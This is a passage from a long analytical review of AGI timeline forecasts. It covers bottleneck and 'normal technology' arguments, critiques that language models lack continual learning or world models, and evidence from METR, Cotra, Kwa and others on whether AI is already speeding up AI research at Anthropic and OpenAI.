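Even excellent AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. In the AI as Normal Technology commentary, Kapoor and Narayanan make this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up only part of a process. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

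1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose AI does half of the work a hundred times faster. The other half takes as long as ever, so overall progress only about doubles. If AI can speed up 90% of the work by the same factor, progress is about 9 times as fast, and at 99% it is about 50 times as fast. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much of the work AI cannot speed up, and nobody knows that figure well.

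The formula also treats the slow part as fixed. A company with a vast supply of AI researchers could plan each experiment more carefully or run smaller ones, and so use less computing time per discovery. Sarma and colleagues report that critics make a similar reply, arguing that highly capable systems would find ways around apparent bottlenecks. They also describe an opposing "persistent bottleneck" position, that a decade or more could separate fully automated AI research from superintelligence. Better algorithms might become harder to find, or hardware and data might run short. One estimate in the review is that language models will use up the available high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Text written by models may replace some of it, but how much is an open question.

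Electricity may be harder to replace. The computation used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030, about 17% a year. Better chips would make up part of the difference, and companies could devote more of their capacity to training, but training computation probably couldn't keep growing at its old rate for long on that much power. A slowdown could delay AGI for a long time if AGI needs another decade of scaling, though it would hardly matter if AGI were two or three generations of models away.

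Kapoor and Narayanan also expect bottlenecks that nobody has noticed, because a shortage may stay hidden until another constraint is removed. They point out that the industry did not realise how important energy infrastructure would be until it started spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. This is a good reason to be cautious about precise forecasts, but it gives no basis for estimating how many years to add.

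### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their "normal" technologies include ones with large effects, such as electricity and the internet. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In their view, a new ability has little effect until people and organisations change how they work, and that change takes longer than the invention itself.

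History gives this case some support. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. AI has spread much faster by some measures, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is far easier than reorganising a factory around one. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials.

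This argument is mainly about when AI will transform the economy, and AGI could arrive long before that. An AI might outperform nearly all drug researchers while the first drugs it designed were still in trials. Slow adoption elsewhere also does little to slow research inside AI companies, whose staff can start using a new model before its public release. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat how fast AI progresses in the lab and how fast it is adopted as separate questions, and note that someone can expect both early AGI and slow economic change.

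Slow adoption could still delay AGI indirectly. Some jobs may be hard for AI to learn without practice, and developers can't collect data on how staff work at a hospital that keeps AI out. Slow sales would also leave less money for the next training run. But these effects are a weaker reason to expect delay than the original argument, and a company that used its own AI researchers well might avoid much of the delay.

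Narayanan and Kapoor kept their view during 2026 but paid more attention to what could overturn it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, and did not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

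The autumn's results did not change this view much. In October, Narayanan made the case again on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The same month, Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, called some attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded a research organisation, partly to test regularly how close AI is to automating AI research. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that how fast AI changes society will depend on how fast people and organisations change.

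Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI automates its own development. The two camps still disagree about what will happen, but both now think the automation of AI research is worth watching closely.

### How much the definition explains

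The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so AGI arrives only when AI has mastered the last of them. Suppose there are 20 broad kinds of non-physical work, and AI has a 90% chance of mastering each one by 2035. If the chances are independent, the chance that it masters all 20 is only 12% (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). In practice the chances are linked, because a better model tends to be better at most things, so the true figure would be higher. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains remain.

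However, most of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project probably comes from different expectations about what will happen, rather than different definitions. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a similarly demanding standard of ability, and the AI Futures Project gives it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The institute's version adds conditions about price, public sale and the panel's agreement, but these seem unlikely to take another twenty years to meet. Sarma and colleagues found more generally that people who share a definition and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions.

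### How reliable the forecasting methods are

The RAND review assesses the main ways of forecasting AGI. It is a broad synthesis rather than a systematic review, and researchers directed language models to draft most of the text, then checked and revised it. Its most basic criticism, which applies to every method, is that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and success in forecasting short, well-defined questions may not carry over.

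In a limited set of past predictions, forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. The panel's date of 2050 was 24 years away, which fits this pattern but doesn't make it wrong. Survey answers can also change quickly. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

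Trend extrapolation at least starts from measurements, but it assumes that the trend will continue, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Most of the AI Futures Project's simple methods have this weakness. A rising test score may also partly reflect developers' efforts to do well on that test, so the method based on the Epoch Capabilities Index may have both weaknesses.

Sarma and colleagues rate specific predicted dates as a weak signal and the general shift towards earlier dates as a strong one, because surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved in that direction. The ratings reflect each signal's consistency and independence, not its accuracy. Even the shift may be less independent than it looks, since forecasters and AI companies share social circles and can make the same mistakes. Individual dates also change. Kokotajlo's went from about 2027 to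 about 2030 in late 2025, and a year later Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

The review therefore recommends using forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the consequences would be so serious. A scenario such as *AI 2027* can likewise be useful even to someone who thinks 2050 is a better guess. It also shows which preparations would come too late. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their own recommendations would not produce results in time if the shortest credible timelines are right.

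## The case that AGI needs a different kind of system

Some researchers think AI companies are improving the wrong kind of system for reaching AGI. They accept that language models will get better at many tasks, but think human-level ability requires something that these models lack and more computing power won't provide. If they are right, nobody has yet designed the last systems before AGI.

### Learning from experience

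A new employee usually keeps improving for months. A language model in use lacks this ability, which researchers call continual learning, because its developer freezes the weights before release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that the model learns nothing from its conversations with users. It has only what training put into the weights and its context, the text it is currently processing, which can include notes from earlier sessions.

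The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that pretraining cannot produce continual learning. He imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice, with its weights changing as it goes. A second network trains on a record of this process until it can predict the first program's moves, and then its weights are frozen. To keep imitating the first program as it learns, the second network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks that is impossible in practice. Pretraining on human text is also a form of imitation, so by this argument a language model picks up what people have learned but not their ability to keep learning.

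Part of the reason is that a language model passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new word. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can build on each other. Models partly get around this limit by writing out their reasoning, since each word they write feeds into the next pass. Byrnes replies that notes help only a reader who can understand them. The weights are the same on every pass, so the model reads its own notes "with fresh eyes" each time.

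One commenter on Byrnes's post replied that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly, and to try another explanation when one fails. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this. Another commenter pointed to a method Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of extra weights for the language model. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning.

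Some people at Anthropic expect the problem to be easier. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei has said there is some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with the sceptics. The two sides probably disagree partly about how much learning would count as a solution. Many customers would be satisfied with a model that remembers their company's coding conventions, but Byrnes would not consider the problem solved.

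### Forming new concepts

Byrnes has proposed a test of the deeper ability. A developer would train a language model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. Ideas in linear algebra build on each other, so a reader who doesn't understand matrices can't make sense of a sentence about eigenvectors. A human student would learn to answer the questions after weeks or months of study, because understanding each idea would help the student understand the next.

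Nobody has run this experiment. It is easier in one way than Demis Hassabis's Einstein Test, because the model is given the new theory and doesn't have to invent it.

Byrnes's evidence is therefore indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, which makes sense if models get most of their understanding from it. People doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. Models also fail more often in unusual private codebases, where many parts interact in ways that nobody has described online. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports a related argument from Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, that language models cannot replace human genius because they don't make creative leaps. Zahavy also argues that AI needs to run physical simulations to build intuition before it derives formulas.

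Results in mathematics have since weakened this argument. In the discussion of his post, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude made progress on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one. OpenAI disclosed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the following month.

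The claim that language models only repeat or rearrange existing knowledge is now hard to defend. Byrnes can still argue that finding an idea within a proof is a much smaller step than creating a new field with its own vocabulary. He also points out that some AI mathematics systems rely on software that checks whether a proof is valid, while people did mathematics for centuries without it. Most other fields have no such checker, so success in mathematics may not carry over to them.

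### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are a dead end. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to build "world models" instead at his start-up, AMI Labs. A world model predicts what will happen in an environment, including the results of each action an agent might take, so the agent can compare actions before choosing one.

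LeCun set out the argument again in Seoul on October 12, 2026. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports his view that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict. For example, anyone can predict that a glass pushed off a table will probably break, but not where each fragment will land. Nam's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that AMI Labs uses a design called Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. This type of network predicts a compressed description of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable detail, so it can represent "broken glass" without predicting the position of every fragment.

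In an interview reported on November 30, LeCun supported his case with a calculation. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word). At three bytes each, 30 trillion tokens take up 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through sight, roughly as much raw data as the largest language models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

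The calculation shows that text leaves out a great deal, but not that AGI needs what is missing. Much of the visual data is redundant, since one moment usually looks almost the same as the next. People born blind reach full human intelligence without sight, though they still learn by moving and touching. Today's leading models also train on images, so an argument against training on text alone doesn't rule them out.

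LeCun also has some experimental evidence. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study on October 29 in which a small model with suitable training data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That suggests size is a poor substitute for the right data, but a good internal picture of the world is only one part of general ability.

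The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) took a more moderate position in a report on the future of the field. The report's chapter on AI with a physical body argues that a system cannot learn how to act by passively reading text or watching video. An agent that acts can test and revise its ideas about cause and effect. But the chapter also describes a body as "not strictly necessary" for learning about causes, and its author saw no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied agents that match people.

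How much this matters for AGI depends on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so a system could meet it without being able to load a dishwasher. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports LeCun's view that current AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, "except for mathematics and software development". Those two fields cover much of AI research. Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, language models could still automate a large part of the search for the systems that would replace them.

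### Learning from little data

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere and in all conditions. Language models likewise need far more text than people do. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 150,000 years to read a training set of 20 trillion words, and people learn to write well from a tiny fraction of that.

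LeCun's other calculation weakens the driving example. At the same rate, a teenager has taken in several hundred terabytes of visual data by 16, and has spent years walking, cycling and judging the speed of cars. The fair comparison is with a pretrained model, which can also learn some new tasks from a few examples. LeCun can argue without contradicting himself that people get more useful experience than language models do, but his figures don't show that people need less data overall. The comparison with reading is stronger evidence that people learn more efficiently.

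This weakness matters most in jobs that leave little written record. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that businesses had been slow to use AI outside coding mainly because the models lacked necessary abilities. He called it "cope" to explain the slowness as a normal delay in adopting new technology. Borrowing an example from Byrnes, he argued that skilled immigrants join an unfamiliar economy almost at once and that AGI should be able to do the same.

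### What AI researchers thought in March 2025

The AAAI report also included a survey of 475 people, of whom 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel of 24 researchers behind the report identified several weaknesses in the systems of the time, including long-term planning, continual learning, causal reasoning and the structured memory that people have for past events.

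The question was about scaling, so a respondent could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI to be a language model with two or three important additions. The survey is also old for this field, since models that reason at length before answering were only months old when the report came out. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem and can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person hours. It is less clear that planning has improved as much, given how the agents' NeurIPS papers turned out.

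### Whether present methods can absorb what is missing

Developers have overcome several limits that once looked fundamental by adding to existing systems. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists the main discoveries behind today's models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the transformer in 2017. The last two are training on human feedback, which made chatbots practical in 2022, and extended written reasoning in 2024. Neither replaced the transformer. Developers achieved written reasoning mostly by training the same kind of network differently, and it got around much of the limit on sequential steps that Byrnes's argument depends on.

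Continual learning might go the same way. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that saved notes, better memory and longer contexts will make an ordinary form of it quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Models differ in how well they use such notes. Given an irrelevant note about an apple, Claude ignored it, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing it up. That looks like a fault that training can fix. Byrnes would say that even perfect notes don't amount to understanding, and the example doesn't show otherwise.

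But a language model may not need that kind of understanding to do AI research. The commenter who debated Byrnes argued that statistics, machine learning and computer science already have well-developed concepts, and that many easy improvements remain within them. Models could then automate much of AI research even if they couldn't invent anything like linear algebra. If AGI needs a new design, those models might help find it.

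At some point, adding to a system makes it a different kind of system, and people disagree about where that point is. Alexander compares AI designs to species and asks how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots. By his account, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning (neural networks with many layers), while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. Christiano calls an AGI prosaic if it requires no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works, so even LeCun's AGI might qualify.

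### How soon a new kind of system could arrive

Someone who thinks AGI needs a new design doesn't have to expect it late. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will last at least *t* more with probability

*a* / (*a* + *t*).

Nine years passed between the transformer and Alexander's post without another advance of that size. The formula therefore gives a median wait of nine more years for the next one, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within a little over five.

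The formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, the same as the chance that it comes within three. It also assumes that one advance is enough. Byrnes and LeCun name different missing pieces, and if AGI needs both, the chance of two independent advances within three years is about 6% (25% of 25%).

Alexander thinks Lindy's law probably overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers is growing fast and AI will increasingly help them. He also expects a shorter delay between discovery and use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went into scaling up, and companies now have the computing power. They could quickly apply it to a new design, though a design that learns from physical action might need data that no company has yet collected.

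His other argument is that companies have little reason to switch while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he says, they will try the alternatives already under discussion, and after "a few months of confusion" scaling will continue from where it stopped. That would happen only if one of those alternatives is the right one. Companies might also be slow to notice a stall, because scores on checkable tasks could keep rising for years while performance on open-ended work barely improved.

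OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he would bet on a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on earlier networks, and would use AI to help find it. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus reads this as a retreat from Altman's earlier statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Altman's concession about design does not necessarily mean he expects AGI later. Patel, who thinks current models lack essential abilities, still expected AGI within "the next decade or two".

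If AGI needs a different kind of system, the design reading of the claim is false, even if today's models do much of the work of finding the replacement. Alignment results from language models might not carry over to the new system. Developers now test a model after freezing its weights, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that this stops working for a system that learns during use, because the system people rely on in June may differ from the one that passed its tests in January.

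## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If AI is already speeding up AI research, AGI will probably come sooner, whether or not it needs a new kind of system. Most of the forecasts for 2027 assume this speedup is already happening. The best direct evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Public data reasonably support the faster pace, but outsiders have a much harder time judging how much of it AI caused, because Anthropic has kept most of that evidence private.

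### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

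METR measured Anthropic's progress using AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable analyses gave speedups from 1.1 times (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 times. METR's overall estimate was "around twice", though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It also limited the claim to well-specified tasks.

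Adding models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, and METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so including the others distorts the comparison. Later calculations based on the report vary greatly depending on which estimate they use.

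METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Anthropic removed METR's reasons from the public report, along with most of the other evidence METR found most informative.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers can't check that conclusion because Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

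### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic had already written in an August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the report, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

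Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters there, though it would hardly affect a forecast. As Cotra (2026) summarises the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than more computing power. In a filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that the company has already crossed it.

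In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then, Anthropic had also become less sure of its own assessment. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, meaning models were scoring too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

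### Cotra's arithmetic

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more, because their labour is only one input. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her calculation of the labour speed-up starts from effective compute, which grows when developers use more training computation or find more efficient algorithms.

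Suppose algorithms normally supply a fraction *s* of the growth. If total growth becomes *k* times as fast and training computation keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve

1 + (*k* − 1)/*s*

times as fast as they used to. With *k* = 2, the answer is 2.5 if algorithms normally supply two thirds of the growth, and 3 if they supply half. Cotra also gets about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. This step assumes that each point on Anthropic's index represents the same percentage increase in effective compute.

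Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster algorithmic progress requires an even larger increase in labour. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. Here it makes the speed of algorithmic progress proportional to

labour^*a* × experiments^(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the weight of labour. Cotra gives labour and experiments equal weight (*a* = 1/2) and assumes that computing power for experiments has stayed on its old trend. Labour must then speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms, which is 4 for a twofold improvement and 9 for a threefold one.

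The answer changes quickly if experiments matter more than labour.

| Weight of labour (*a*) | Labour speed-up needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | Labour speed-up needed for algorithms to improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 1/2 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 27 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 81 |

At a weight of one quarter, Anthropic's researchers would have to be working at least 16 times faster, more than even they report. Someone who thinks experiments are the main bottleneck should therefore probably conclude that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses, or that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power. Tadepalli raised the second possibility. If experiments had twice the computing power that the old trend would have provided, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would halve, to between 2 and 4.5.

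Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, so it needs more and more research effort to keep up the new pace. The number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate, so the extra effort has to come from AI.

To illustrate the size of this effect with made-up figures, suppose research effort (labour and experiments combined) normally has to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. A company working at 2.5 times that rate for three months uses up seven and a half months' worth of ideas, four and a half more than usual. It then needs about 1.3 times as much research effort as it otherwise would. If labour and experiments carry equal weight and labour supplies all of the increase, labour has to rise by a further factor of about 1.7 (1.3 squared). The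 speed-up needed is then about 10 (2.5² × 1.7). After six months at the faster rate, it would be about 18.

Cotra's own guess is that today's speed-up is about tenfold, with "substantially more or less" plausible. A tenfold speed-up here is as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passed outside, and could think, read and type at that speed. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because a team has to divide up the work and coordinate.

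Some of the uncertainty is about whether better algorithms come from research labour at all. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Researchers do much of the work of improving data, but a company can also buy more data. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, so the same split may not hold at Anthropic.

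METR's starting figure affects the answer at least as much. If the 1.4-fold estimate is right and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.32 times the old rate. That would mean algorithms were improving about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as before. With Cotra's equal weights, labour would have to be only 2.2 to 2.7 times as fast, without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

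### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's records of its staff's code output suggest a labour speed-up of about the same size. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

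Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the true gain in research output. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. With the same kind of formula that Cotra uses, research output then rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of 8.

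The total gain depends only weakly on how well code can substitute for other work, such as thinking about results. If extra code is a good substitute, researchers will have moved most of their time into coding, and AI needs to make each hour of coding only about five times as productive to explain the eightfold rise. If extra code is a poor substitute, they will have moved much of their time to other work, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive, perhaps 23-fold. The total gain is between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases.

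The gain is smaller if AI mostly speeds up unimportant code. Allowing for that, Kwa estimates a range of 2.33 to 2.66. AI may also write longer programs for the same job. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers using AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to around 2.

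AI also writes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. Such code is easy to produce in large amounts and adds little to research.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone increase labour about 2.5-fold, although others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. By Cotra's formulas, that increase would make overall progress only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. This is close to METR's estimate from all developers' models, but the match may be a coincidence. The code figures stop in June, before Anthropic had its latest models, and they leave out help with reading, planning or interpreting results. If AI also makes the non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

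The trend in the code figures is more impressive than the estimate for any one quarter. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times. Kwa points out that AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so longer programs probably don't explain much of it.

### What staff report about their own speed

Cotra notes that a tenfold labour speed-up "lines up surprisingly well" with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. This agreement deserves little weight, because people have been bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 experiment, which randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

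Much of that slowdown may have come from inexperience, which hardly applies to Anthropic's staff in 2026. METR tried to repeat the experiment but could not get a reliable answer. METR (2026) reported in February that many more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the remaining sample understates the speed-up. METR thought AI was helping developers more than in early 2025, but its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

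Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but they ask people to compare their work with what they imagine it would be without AI. In March, Anthropic asked its staff how much AI had increased their output, and the median answer was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings. The article calls this very unlikely. When OpenAI researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their latest models, their answers implied a much smaller benefit.

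Surveys can also lead a company to underestimate the speed-up. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

### Causes other than AI

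Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, does not account for Anthropic's faster progress. METR had access to the company's internal figures, so its judgment is stronger evidence than an outside estimate would be. Extra computing power for experiments could still explain the faster progress.

A change in training methods could also explain much of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when developers used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the first reasoning models. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's doubling to AI assistance, because the agents of 2024 were not good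 enough. Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of training later.

Epoch AI supports part of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on METR's measurements, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow as fast.

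METR agrees that causes other than AI probably affected the pace in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about why progress has stayed fast since. OpenAI's pace also stayed high after it doubled in 2024, without much help from AI. Nostalgebraist's explanation therefore fits the public data about as well as METR's. METR's main advantage is that it saw Anthropic's internal evidence.

Anthropic's progress may also have jumped once, when it moved to the larger Mythos models, and sped up by less than METR's figure suggests. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits the data quite well. Once unreleased models are included, it is hard to argue that the jump was the only change. Mowshowitz writes that this was a defensible reading of the public models, but that adding the latest internal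 ones raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Revenue might be a better measure than benchmarks, since customers pay for models that are useful to them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total accelerated largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it, so the acceleration isn't a clear sign that either company's growth has sped up.

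### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

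The loss record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

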